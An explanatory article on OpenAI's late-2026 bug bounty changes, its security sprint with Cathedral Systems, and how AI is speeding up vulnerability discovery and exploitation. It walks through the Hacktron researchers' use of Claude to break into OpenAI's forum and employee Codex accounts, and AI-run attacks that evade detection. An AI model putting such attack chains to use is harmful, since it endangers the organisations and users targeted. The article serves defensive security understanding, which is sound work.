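# OpenAI's November 2026 security measures: larger bug bounties and an AI security sprint with Cathedral Systems

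## What OpenAI announced on 2 November 2026

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. On 2 November 2026 it published two posts about the security of its own systems. In one, it raised the rewards it pays to outsiders who report security flaws in its products. In the other, it said it was preparing an internal security sprint, a short, concentrated effort to find and fix weaknesses in its systems. Researchers from the startup Cathedral Systems would take part, using OpenAI's models.

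Former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the second Trump administration's since-disbanded cost-cutting body, founded Cathedral. About a week before the announcement, the company had become known for entering the business systems of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors.

OpenAI had taken similar measures before it raised its bug bounties and took on Cathedral Systems as a new partner in November 2026. It opened its bug bounty programme in April 2023 to security researchers, ethical hackers and technology enthusiasts anywhere in the world (OpenAI, 2023). Abdullahi reported in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* that in 2025 it engaged an outside firm, SpecterOps, to attack its systems continuously. OpenAI had also already run one large sprint with its own models.

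### The two posts

The bug bounty changes took effect immediately. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that OpenAI raised its reward ranges for all but the least serious flaws and added bonuses for good reports, for returning researchers, and for testing newly launched features during short campaigns. The new ranges also apply to reports that researchers had already submitted but OpenAI had not yet paid for.

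All of this concerns the Security Bug Bounty. In March, OpenAI launched a separate programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for meaningful abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026).

The sprint post describes a plan and gives less detail. In *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI*, OpenAI says its own teams and "new researchers and security partners" will use its models to test its systems. It names Cathedral, whose researchers will work "alongside our teams to challenge our defenses". Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive and co-founder, says in a statement that the two companies will look for weaknesses and test fixes together.

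The previous sprint gives an idea of the working method. OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to it, according to webindia123's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI. The engineers used Codex to investigate suspected flaws, reproduce them in isolated environments and prepare patches for review. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, a web page about what seems to be the same sprint, reports that more than 250 people worked across more than 100 service areas. OpenAI has since turned the sprint into a year-round operation called the Defense Factory, in which its engineers use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes.

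webindia123 also reported two neighbouring measures that are easy to mix up with the sprint. OpenAI has widened its monitoring of its own advanced models, during training and evaluation as well as in use. And through Daybreak, its programme for giving defenders access to its models for security work, it has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to organisations that protect essential services and digital infrastructure. The monitoring is there to catch risks that come from the models, and the Daybreak money helps other organisations defend themselves. The sprint is about OpenAI's own systems.

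The work in the two posts divides roughly like this:

- Independent researchers look for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's products from outside, report them privately and collect a reward if the finding qualifies.
- OpenAI's engineers check the findings, direct the models, review the patches and put the fixes into service.
- OpenAI's models search for flaws, try to reproduce them and draft patches. In the coming sprint they will also be the tools with which Cathedral attacks.
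- Cathedral's researchers attack OpenAI's systems with OpenAI's permission and help to test whether the fixes hold.

Cathedral remains a separate company, and Kliger still runs it. In the statement, Kliger praises OpenAI for "partnering with outside security firms". Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI hired the Cathedral researchers who got into Anthropic.

*OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) summarised the change as a rise to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. That figure is the maximum, not the usual payment. The base bounty, meaning the reward before any bonus, stops at $100,000 even for OpenAI's top class of finding, and only bonuses can raise a payment above that.

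### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. To illustrate a common type, suppose a chat service lets users upload files, gives each file a number, and puts that number in the file's web address, so that one user's tax return sits at an address ending in 48213. The server checks that whoever opens the address has logged in, but not that the file belongs to them. Anyone with an account can therefore change the last digit and read a stranger's document.

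A curious user could find this by accident in minutes. What happens next depends a good deal on whether that user has somewhere to report it. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find vulnerabilities and report them privately under published rules. The rules set the scope, meaning the systems researchers may test and the actions they may take. Companies often add a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Without that promise, an honest user who has just opened a stranger's tax return has some reason not to report it.

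To show that the flaw is real without reading anyone's private files, a researcher can open two accounts, upload a harmless file with the first and fetch it with the second. A short script that does this is a proof of concept, a demonstration that a reported vulnerability exists and that someone can use it. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI says a reliable proof of concept helps engineers write the fix because it isolates the bug, shows when an attacker can exploit it and demonstrates the impact.

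The company then grades the flaw as low, medium, high or critical, and in a bug bounty the grade sets the range of the reward. Small details can change the grade. If the chat service numbers its files in sequence, an attacker can write a loop that downloads every file users have uploaded, and the flaw is plausibly critical. A reviewer might grade the same missing check as medium if the service used long random strings instead, because an attacker would have to know a file's address already.

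Grading involves judgement, even when a machine does it. When OpenAI had Codex grade batches of findings during its sprint, the labels were at first too broad and varied with the wording of the instructions. In response, the company set down the grading criteria in versioned documents and had people spot-check the results.

Before anyone writes a patch, an agent in OpenAI's process checks that the flaw exists in the running service, using a temporary, isolated copy of the system. A finding counts as validated only when there is evidence that the agent reproduced it. Reading the code and concluding that the check looks absent is not enough. The agent also looks for duplicates, since an automated scan may have already found the same missing check.

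Next, the finding has to reach the team responsible for the routine that serves files. In a large company it is often unclear which team that is, and a report sent to the wrong one can sit there for weeks. The repair in this example is a small check that the person requesting a file owns it before the routine sends it. An agent can draft the change and test that the second account now gets an error and that the first account can still open its own file. A person then reviews the patch.

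Even then the flaw may be open. Engineers can accept a patch into the code on Tuesday while some servers keep running the old version until Friday. OpenAI ran into this delay during its sprint, and its procedure now includes a new test of the live fix before anyone closes the case.

An AI agent might have found the flaw before an outsider reported it. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* names Operator and deep research as early examples among the company's products. An agent checking the chat service could read the source code and notice that the routine for deleting files checks ownership but the routine for downloading them does not. It could then start a test copy of the service and test the flaw with two accounts. The company's own agents have an advantage over most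 attackers here because the company can give them the code.

A red team might also have found it. Red teams are people, or AI agents, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and they tend to go further than bounty hunters. A bounty hunter who can read one file belonging to somebody else has enough for a complete report and would normally stop there. A red team would try to use the files to get deeper into the system, because steps that look minor by themselves can do damage when combined. For example, an employee of the chat service might once have uploaded a document containing the password to an administration page, and from that page the attackers could reach the customer database.

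SpecterOps did this kind of work for OpenAI in 2025, when it simulated attacks on the company's corporate, cloud and production environments, according to Abdullahi. Cathedral's role in the sprint, as OpenAI describes it, is also close to a red team's, except that its researchers will use OpenAI's own AI models and work alongside the people fixing the flaws.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The bounty post has enough detail for a researcher to estimate what a finding might earn. Much less is public about the sprint, which limits how well outsiders can judge it.

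EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reported on 3 November that OpenAI had not announced when the sprint would begin. The coverage does not give the sprint's length either.

OpenAI also did not name the systems the sprint will cover. This is probably the most important gap, since "our systems" could mean ChatGPT, the office software, the research computers or the storage that holds the models. In a Reuters story published the day after the announcement, as reported by EconoTimes, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. They described a code repository in which staff could see technical details of projects other than their own, and internal model-testing environments that nobody regularly reviewed for security. OpenAI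 told Reuters that it restricts access to sensitive work, that the main repository does not hold all its code or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that its internal tools now get regular reviews. A sprint that included the testing environments would be more thorough than one limited to the public products.

On 6 November OpenAI announced that it would work with another security firm, Hacktron, on whether its systems are secure when they interact with external services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). That project is separate from the Cathedral sprint. OpenAI may have given this area to Hacktron instead of Cathedral, or the two efforts may overlap.

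The contract's value and form of payment are also unknown. Cathedral might receive a fee, free use of the models, or little beyond publicity, which has some value for a young security company. Kliger's praise of OpenAI carries less weight because it comes from a business partner.

The press accounts also don't mention any rules for Cathedral's researchers, such as which models they will get, what data they may see, or when they must stop. The bug bounty rules are public, whereas Cathedral's researchers will presumably work under a private agreement. That agreement could well be stricter, but nobody outside the two companies can check.

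OpenAI does not appear to have promised to publish the results of the new sprint. It did release figures about its earlier sprint, including that it closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. In the same account, it committed to keep publishing what it learns, along with practical guidance for other companies, so some figures will probably appear. However, the earlier figures were OpenAI's own totals, without a list of the flaws behind them, and the company has not said whether Cathedral may publish its own account.

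## Why OpenAI says traditional cyber defenses are no longer enough

Hale (2026), in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*, reported the larger bug bounties for the news site TechRadar on 3 November 2026, the day after OpenAI announced them. The quote in the headline is a heading on OpenAI's Defense Factory web page, which was online by early September. Directly below the heading, OpenAI writes that AI agents can now run long attacks using open-weight models. The makers of these models publish the weights, so anyone can run a copy on their own machines, and the maker cannot see what they do with it.

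OpenAI says traditional defenses "alone" are no longer enough, and it does not suggest that anyone drop them. These defenses are mostly installing fixes promptly, limiting what each person and program can reach, and watching for intruders. On the same page, OpenAI presents the Defense Factory as an addition to the security tools a company already has. The page is also partly an advertisement, and it ends by inviting readers to apply for OpenAI's cyber models and talk to their account team. OpenAI makes money if other companies believe its argument, though the argument may still be right.

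OpenAI's president, Brockman, made the case at more length in *The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 blog post. He starts from the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that break-in, OpenAI's own models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks, according to sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced work and put stricter controls around it, Maundrill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

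Put as a chain of premises, the argument goes like this:

1. AI makes vulnerabilities cheaper to find.
2. Attackers get the same help as defenders, a few months later.
3. The time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it is therefore shrinking.
4. So defenders should search their own systems with AI before attackers do.

The advice at the end also depends on an assumption that is easy to pass over, namely that defenders can fix what they find.

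OpenAI made the same argument to a wider audience in an August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The letter asks readers to accept that "status quo security won't be enough". The weaknesses it lists are mostly old and ordinary: excessive permissions, weak logins, unpatched software and outdated systems. It asks every organisation to treat the problem as urgently as an ongoing incident, using cheap models for broad searches and the strongest ones for the hardest problems. It says security companies should continuously test defenses against the best models and help customers install fixes. It calls on governments to share threat intelligence and pay for the defense of hospitals, water utilities and local authorities that cannot afford their own, and on AI companies to provide model access, money and training.

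### AI has made flaws cheaper to find

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI.

A count of records is an imperfect measure because it rises when more people look for flaws or report them, and because the flaws vary widely in severity. Microsoft's figures are harder to dismiss, since a company does not usually patch a flaw that doesn't exist. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume.

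Attacking software also takes less skill than it used to. In the spring, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the company's Mythos Preview model to look overnight for flaws that would let an outsider run code on someone else's machine. In the morning they had a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to attack. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its Opus 4.6 model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

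In a smaller example from Brockman, ChatGPT found 13 issues in his personal website, a simple static site, in about 15 minutes, then spent about an hour fixing them. He says many of the 13 probably could not have done harm by themselves, and the same may be true of many issues in the larger counts.

AI has made suspected software flaws much easier to find, but many of them turn out not to be real. Patch the Planet is OpenAI's initiative to find and fix flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. According to *Patch the Planet*, an account of the work by OpenAI, even the best models produce many false positives, so engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits checked every security issue by hand before it reached a maintainer, one of the often unpaid people who look after a piece of software. Confirming a flaw therefore still takes somebody's time, though probably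 less than it used to.

### Attackers get the same help, a little later

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI began limiting its strongest cyber capabilities to defenders it trusts. Since then, Brockman writes, other companies have released open-weight models whose cyber capabilities are only a few months behind. OpenAI calls this gap the "defender's window". Defenders also have a lasting advantage because they have access to their own source code.

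Estimates from outside OpenAI roughly agree about the gap. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. It also cites a British government assessment that AI cyber capabilities now double every four months, compared with every eight previously. If both figures are right, attackers using an open model that is seven months behind have somewhat less than a third of the frontier's capability. This is a very rough estimate, since capability has no standard unit of measurement, but it suggests that a seven-month lead is useful to defenders and that little of the advantage remains after a year.

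There is good evidence that attackers already use AI for more than advice. In most of the operations described in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), AI systems carried out or coordinated the attack, while humans chose the targets and looked through what the systems had stolen. One Russian espionage group had a workflow that automatically rebuilt its hacking tools whenever security products detected them.

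These cases come from a company watching its own platform, so they are a poor guide to how common such attacks are. The same is true of an earlier Anthropic study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026), the study included only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Anthropic also cannot see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted in February that the US government also had no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack relied on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods.

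*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, draws a different conclusion. It cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89 percent between 2024 and 2025, but argues that AI is mostly making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and available to more people. It warns that defenders risk "preparing for the wrong fight" if they fixate on AI-discovered zero-days, flaws for which no patch exists yet.

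CSIS and OpenAI disagree less than it seems, since the weaknesses listed in the open letter are just as mundane. But CSIS does undercut the idea that a company should start by hunting for exotic new flaws, because a company that leaves old passwords exposed has more urgent problems to fix.

### How Hacktron got into OpenAI employees' accounts

OpenAI has itself suffered such an attack. On 25 July 2026, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to help them take over ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini (online handles rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob) described the attack in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026). They published it on 13 September, which is why press reports date the story to that month.

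The researchers targeted OpenAI's community forum, which another company hosts on its Discourse software. Visitors can sign in with their OpenAI account, and the researchers suspected that whoever controlled the forum might be able to use that connection to reach OpenAI itself.

They first needed a way into the forum. They knew from earlier attempts that Discourse was a hard target, so on 23 July they turned to the components it relies on, in particular one that reads uploaded images. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the software and asked it to check that component for security problems. Claude found that the installed version lacked some security fixes. The component's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, but Discourse was still using a version without the change.

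Early on 25 July the team had control of the forum. A second flaw, in how OpenAI had set up its sign-in system, then let them take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who logged in to the forum, including ordinary users as well as staff.

The potential damage was large because people connect these accounts to other services. The team could reach OpenAI's internal code repositories through an employee's Codex. In theory, they could also reach email and the messaging service Slack for anyone who had linked them. To prove their access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers used the employee's Codex to submit a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's main repository. They stopped there, by their count less than 72 hours after the initial discovery.

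Some of the press coverage was less precise. People using Claude got into accounts, and the model behind ChatGPT was not involved, but the headline of CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* could suggest that one model broke another. CBS News also wrote of a single employee's account, whereas Hacktron describes several. It is also unclear how much of the work each Claude model did. Hacktron credits Opus 4.8 with examining the image component, while a commentator quoted in Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian news report, *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*, says the team carried out the attack with the newer Opus 5.

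OpenAI confirmed a fix on its side about 14 hours after the team's first report. Discourse had its own fix ready two days later and began isolating its image processing as a further precaution. On 1 September OpenAI paid the team $6,500, noting that its bug bounty rules explicitly excluded testing against the forum and that the award was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side. In November it chose Hacktron to test for weaknesses in its connections to outside services, the kind the team had used.

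Three people with a commercial model got from a public forum to the internal code of one of the best-resourced AI companies in the world. Сизов reports that Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, concluded that anyone can now break into a company like OpenAI with tools that cost $200 a month. That goes a bit far. Claude did some of the searching, but experienced people picked the forum, guessed that the sign-in link would be worth attacking and knew which component to examine. A novice with the same subscription might have spent three days on the wrong part of the system. However, a criminal group can hire three people with the necessary skills.

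The case also complicates the advice that companies should search their own systems first. The entry point was a third-party component in software that another company made and hosted, on a site that was off limits to researchers under OpenAI's bounty rules. A search limited to OpenAI's own code could have caught the sign-in flaw but missed everything before it.

### Less time to fix

No public measurement from 2026 directly shows how quickly attackers now exploit the average flaw after its discovery. The strongest indirect evidence is how companies have changed their rules.

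When researchers find a flaw in somebody else's software, they usually tell the maker privately and announce that they will publish after a set period. The deadline pushes the maker to fix the flaw and eventually warns the users. Publication also informs attackers, so the period has to be long enough for a repair. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, shortens most of these periods for flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027:

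| | Until now | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of high or critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Calling in an outside coordinator if the maker does not reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch is available | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication of flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

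Anthropic argues that the 90-day norm assumed humans would write the fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Models can now help with the fixes, and different models will increasingly find the same flaws.

Rediscovery matters because it determines how well secrecy protects users. Suppose, hypothetically, that someone else has a 1% chance each month of finding a given flaw. The risk over a 90-day wait is then about 3%, and secrecy protects users well. At 20% a month, the risk is nearly half, and users spend those three months exposed without knowing it. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve but gives no rate, so outsiders can't check whether 30 days is the right wait.

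The policy allows exceptions. Flaws in critical infrastructure, or in specifications that many products share, can take longer to repair, so Anthropic will agree on a schedule with the maker. The deadlines also do not apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that Anthropic is still holding serious reports that have passed the old 90-day deadline, and has given those maintainers 30 more days. Some makers evidently missed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

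OpenAI encountered the same problem with PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. According to OpenAI's 21 October post *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to find a critical flaw in PHP, and another firm, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, ranked the discovery among AI's most consequential in security.

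The response took two months. Out of it OpenAI drew a five-stage plan for flaws that affect many products at once, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also have the strongest models look for ways around it and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example.
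3. Governments join.
4. Once the fix and the publication plans are settled, more distributors, service providers and operators hear about the flaw.
5. The patch comes out, with guidance, and the responders keep helping while operators install it.

The maintainers decide who hears about a flaw early, based on how much an organisation protects, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Telling more organisations lets more of them protect their customers in time, but it also raises the risk of a leak. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators for advice on that balance and on how long the wait should be. It has also asked whether governments should be allowed to use a flaw to break into and repair their own systems when they have lost administrative access.

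*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) says the community struggled at the end of the PHP response, even though the effort was coordinated. The response took two months, and from January Anthropic will normally allow only 30 days for a serious flaw. Anthropic's policy does not bind OpenAI, and PHP might well have qualified for an exception. But if a well-funded coalition needs 60 days, a volunteer with a day job will find it hard to meet a 30-day deadline.

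### Attackers still use only a small share

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, and Clubic reports that this share has barely changed. This is the strongest evidence against alarm, and it comes from the same figures that show the surge. If AI had made attacks as easy as it has made finding vulnerabilities, one would expect the share to rise.

Even with a steady 1.4% share, the number of exploited flaws has about doubled because the total has grown. That share of 100,000 flaws is about 1,400, compared with under 700 for 2025, when the total was less than half as large. If the flaws AI finds were mostly harmless, the exploited share should have fallen as more of them were found, but it hasn't.

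The count covers only exploitation that somebody noticed, and quiet attackers can go undetected for a long time, so the share for 2026 may still rise. The figure also doesn't show that AI carried out the extra attacks, since criminals can exploit a published flaw without AI.

For defenders, the 1.4% figure matters mainly for deciding which flaws to fix first. About 98 or 99 of every 100 recorded flaws will probably never hurt anyone, so a team that works through them in the order they arrive will waste most of its effort. Brockman seems to agree, as he calls it an "anti-goal" to produce more findings that people then have to check.

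### Fixing lags behind finding

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in other people's software. In a critical review of the ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of these flaws were marked as fixed.

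The true fix rate is probably somewhat higher, because some of those reports will have been recent and maintainers may fix flaws without anyone updating the ledger. But even if five times as many had been fixed, roughly four out of five reported flaws would still be open, and another model may find any of them before it is fixed.

In its coverage of the open letter, CPO Magazine notes that organisations were struggling with patching and outdated systems long before AI attacks, largely because they lacked money and staff. AI-written reports, many of them wrong, now add to the workload.

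How much does this weaken OpenAI's case for its own sprint? Less than the ledger suggests, because the ledger measures something different.

Anthropic reports flaws to outside developers who may not have time to fix them, whereas OpenAI owns most of the code its sprint will examine and can order its own staff to put other work aside and fix it. The fixes Microsoft shipped in October show that a rich company can release many in a short time. The gap between finding and fixing flaws matters more for software OpenAI gets from others, such as its forum, because it has to report a flaw and wait for a fix.

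It matters most for the open letter's audience. A hospital with two IT staff gains little from a model that finds 300 flaws in an afternoon unless someone helps install the patches. The letter calls for that kind of help from security companies, governments and AI developers.

### What patching, access limits and monitoring still do

Patching would have stopped Hacktron at the first step. The attack worked because the corrected code, which had existed for about a year, had not reached the forum. AI makes such delays more dangerous because a model can compare an installed program with its latest version and list what is missing. Where an organisation cannot install a patch without interrupting an essential service, OpenAI's letter recommends protecting the weak system in other ways and checking that those protections work.

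Limits on access determine how far an intruder can get after a defense has failed. Under the principle of least privilege, each account can reach only what its owner's work requires. In the Hacktron case, a forum login led to a ChatGPT account, then to Codex, and then to the company's code. A second check at any of those points, such as a fresh login before Codex could touch the main repository, might have ended the attack there. Brockman writes that OpenAI is designing its systems so that several independent controls must fail at once before anything catastrophic can happen. This kind of protection works even against flaws that nobody has found yet.

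Monitoring has weakened more than the other traditional defences. Many security products recognise an attacker's tools by their signatures, which are patterns taken from earlier attacks. That works as long as new tools take a lot of effort to make. The Russian group in Anthropic's report could rebuild its tools automatically after each detection, so a signature would have been out of date almost as soon as defenders wrote it. Speed is also a problem. Andrew Rubin, chief executive of the security company Illumio, told Axios that organisations no longer have time to detect, investigate and respond before the damage is done. Rubin sells security products, but an analyst who reads an alert the next morning is unlikely to stop an attack that takes hours.

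OpenAI's answer is to speed up its monitoring. According to Brockman, AI now sorts almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person sees them. OpenAI is also connecting more of those alerts to limited automatic responses, though people still make the most consequential decisions.

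## How OpenAI's bug bounty pays after the change

OpenAI sets a base bounty according to how severe the flaw is and which product it affects, then multiplies that amount by up to three bonuses. On 2 November 2026 the company raised most of the base ranges and introduced a standing set of bonuses. The highest base bounty, $100,000, has not changed since March 2025.

### From report to payment

The chat service that let users open each other's files had a very common type of flaw called an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. Somebody who found one in ChatGPT would submit a report and a proof of concept through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes for other companies. OpenAI chose Bugcrowd to manage submissions and rewards when it opened its bug bounty programme in 2023.

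A bug report first has to be in scope. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* listed the original categories as ChatGPT, the API (which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models), API keys, third-party corporate targets, the research organisation and other OpenAI targets. Each category had its own reward tiers, and some could not reach the programme's maximum, so the same flaw could earn more in one product than in another. That is still true, because the new $30,000 ceiling for critical flaws applies to core products such as ChatGPT, Codex and the API.

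GBHackers reported that the third-party category restricted further security testing against the outside companies. A researcher who came across OpenAI data at a supplier could report it, but had no general permission to attack the supplier.

If the report is in scope, OpenAI tries to reproduce the flaw and a reviewer grades it. The grade and the product determine the payment range, and the reviewer picks an amount within it. Flaws that sound similar can earn very different amounts if their grades differ. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, an Italian news report, says that researchers from Parameter Labs received $5,000 under the old rates for a flaw that let them read private chats. The same article gives a flaw that exposes users' messages as an example of an exceptional finding, which could earn up to $100,000 under those rates, twenty times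 as much. OpenAI may have had good reasons to rank the Parameter Labs flaw lower, for instance if an attacker could reach only a few chats that way.

OpenAI then applies the bonuses and pays. Under its November 2025 policy (OpenAI, 2025), it also assigns CVE identifiers, the security industry's catalogue numbers for vulnerabilities, to flaws that outsiders report in its products. OpenAI adds the record to the public list and promises to credit the researchers. For professional researchers, the credit may be worth more than a small bounty.

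Researchers need OpenAI's permission before they publish anything. At the launch, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the security team aimed to grant permission within 90 days of receiving a report. Researchers could not use threats to hurry the company, and anyone who tried extortion lost the safe harbor for that flaw.

### Which rewards went up

For medium, high and critical findings, the midpoint between the lowest and highest reward is now on average more than four times what it was, according to Pogorelec.

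Press coverage gives the new maximum payments for critical flaws but not the new ranges for medium- and high-severity ones. The old rates are also only partly known. TechTarget reported in 2023 that OpenAI paid between $200 and $6,500 per flaw, depending on severity and impact, and that the maximum was $20,000.

OpenAI seems to have kept its 2023 range of $200 to $6,500 for a long time. In spring 2025, it ran a promotion for access-control flaws, which include IDORs, with rewards that Abdullahi put at $400 to $13,000. Both ends are exactly double the 2023 figures, which is hard to explain unless the ordinary range was still the same in 2025. The $6,500 that OpenAI paid Hacktron in September 2026 also matches the top of the 2023 range, though this could be a coincidence.

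| Finding | Old base bounty | Base bounty since 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | From $200 | No increase reported |
| Medium and high | Somewhere within $200 to $6,500 | Higher, but coverage gives no amounts |
| Critical, in a core product | Apparently up to $6,500 | Up to $30,000 |
| Exceptional critical | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000 |

The quadrupling is plausible on these figures, though they are too incomplete to confirm it. If the old range for critical flaws ended at $6,500, its midpoint was at most $6,500. A range that ends at $30,000 has a midpoint of at least $15,000, so the midpoint must have risen by a factor of at least 2.3. A move from $2,500–$6,500 to $6,000–$30,000, for example, would quadruple the midpoint from $4,500 to $18,000, though the two lower ends are invented for illustration. The ceiling alone rose by a factor of about 4.6.

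An average over three grades can also hide large differences between them. OpenAI's statement would be true if the midpoint had risen sixfold for medium flaws, fourfold for high flaws and threefold for critical flaws, since the average would be 4.3. It would also be true if the medium and critical figures were swapped, which would matter a lot to a researcher who mostly finds medium flaws.

The typical payout may have risen much less than the midpoints. Shortly after the programme opened, researchers had found 14 vulnerabilities and the average payout was $1,287.50 (Fortune, 2023). Most rewards were between $200 and $300, and a single reward of $6,500 raised the average. The sample is small and early, but rewards of $200 to $300 suggest low-severity flaws, and OpenAI did not announce an increase for those. If the mix of reports is still similar, many researchers who send a valid report this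 winter will get about what they would have got in 2023, apart from any bonus.

### How $100,000 becomes $171,925

The exact maximum is $171,925, which most reports round to $172,000. According to Punto Informatico, the calculation starts with an exceptional finding at the full $100,000 base. OpenAI multiplies this by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recent feature and by 1.15 if the report is high quality. The last bonus is for researchers in the top loyalty tier.

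The article does not state the loyalty factor, but one can work it out from the others:

- $100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 = $149,500
- $171,925 ÷ $149,500 = 1.15

The division gives exactly 1.15, which is good evidence that OpenAI multiplies the bonuses together. If it added them, the three would total 60% and the maximum would be $160,000, which is $11,925 less than with compounding.

With these factors one can estimate other payouts, assuming that OpenAI applies the same ones to lower grades:

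| Bonuses | $5,000 base | $30,000 base | $100,000 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Good report | $5,750 | $34,500 | $115,000 |
| Good report, top loyalty tier | $6,613 | $39,675 | $132,250 |
| Good report, recent feature | $7,475 | $44,850 | $149,500 |
| All three | $8,596 | $51,578 | $171,925 |

The $172,000 in the headlines includes a loyalty bonus, so a first-time researcher can earn at most $149,500. OpenAI pays at most about $52,000 for an ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT, including every bonus, which is less than a third of the headline figure.

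Researchers have the most control over the quality bonus, since anyone can take another day to write a clear report with a working proof of concept. It is unclear whether the bonus will lead to better reports. Because it grows with the base payment, a good report on a $1,000 flaw earns an extra $150, which may not pay for the extra day, while the same care adds $15,000 to the largest base payment.

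The loyalty programme has five tiers, with larger bonuses at the higher ones. OpenAI calls the top tier 31337, hacker slang for "elite" with digits in place of letters. Coverage doesn't include the bonuses for the four lower tiers or the requirements for moving up, beyond taking part over time. If the top tier adds 15%, the bonus can't make a large difference to a single payment, though it might matter more over a year to someone who reports bugs every month.

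The 30% bonus for recent features is twice as large as either of the others. It makes sense for OpenAI to pay more for flaws in new code, which has had less testing, and a flaw found in the first weeks has had less time to do harm. The short campaigns for new features will also have their own bonus pools, according to Pogorelec. The coverage doesn't explain how the pools relate to the 30% bonus, how large they are, or how OpenAI divides them. OpenAI might use a pool to fund the 30% bonus during a campaign, or it might share out the pool on top of that bonus. The second option could push a payment slightly above $171,925, although that would seem to conflict with OpenAI's stated maximum.

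All three bonuses together add 72%, but moving up a grade can easily be worth more. The maximum base payout for the exceptional grade is more than triple the maximum for critical.

### Payment for earlier reports

The increase applies to reports still waiting for a reward and to some bounties OpenAI had already paid. If OpenAI awarded a bounty in the 30 days before the announcement and the new ranges would have made it larger, OpenAI pays the difference. Pogorelec writes that the calculation includes base and loyalty awards. Bonuses for report quality and recent features apparently do not count.

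In an example with invented amounts, a researcher received $4,000 on 20 October for a high-severity flaw. Under the new ranges, OpenAI would have set the base at $15,000, and the researcher's 5% tier bonus would bring the total to $15,750. OpenAI would now pay the $11,750 difference.

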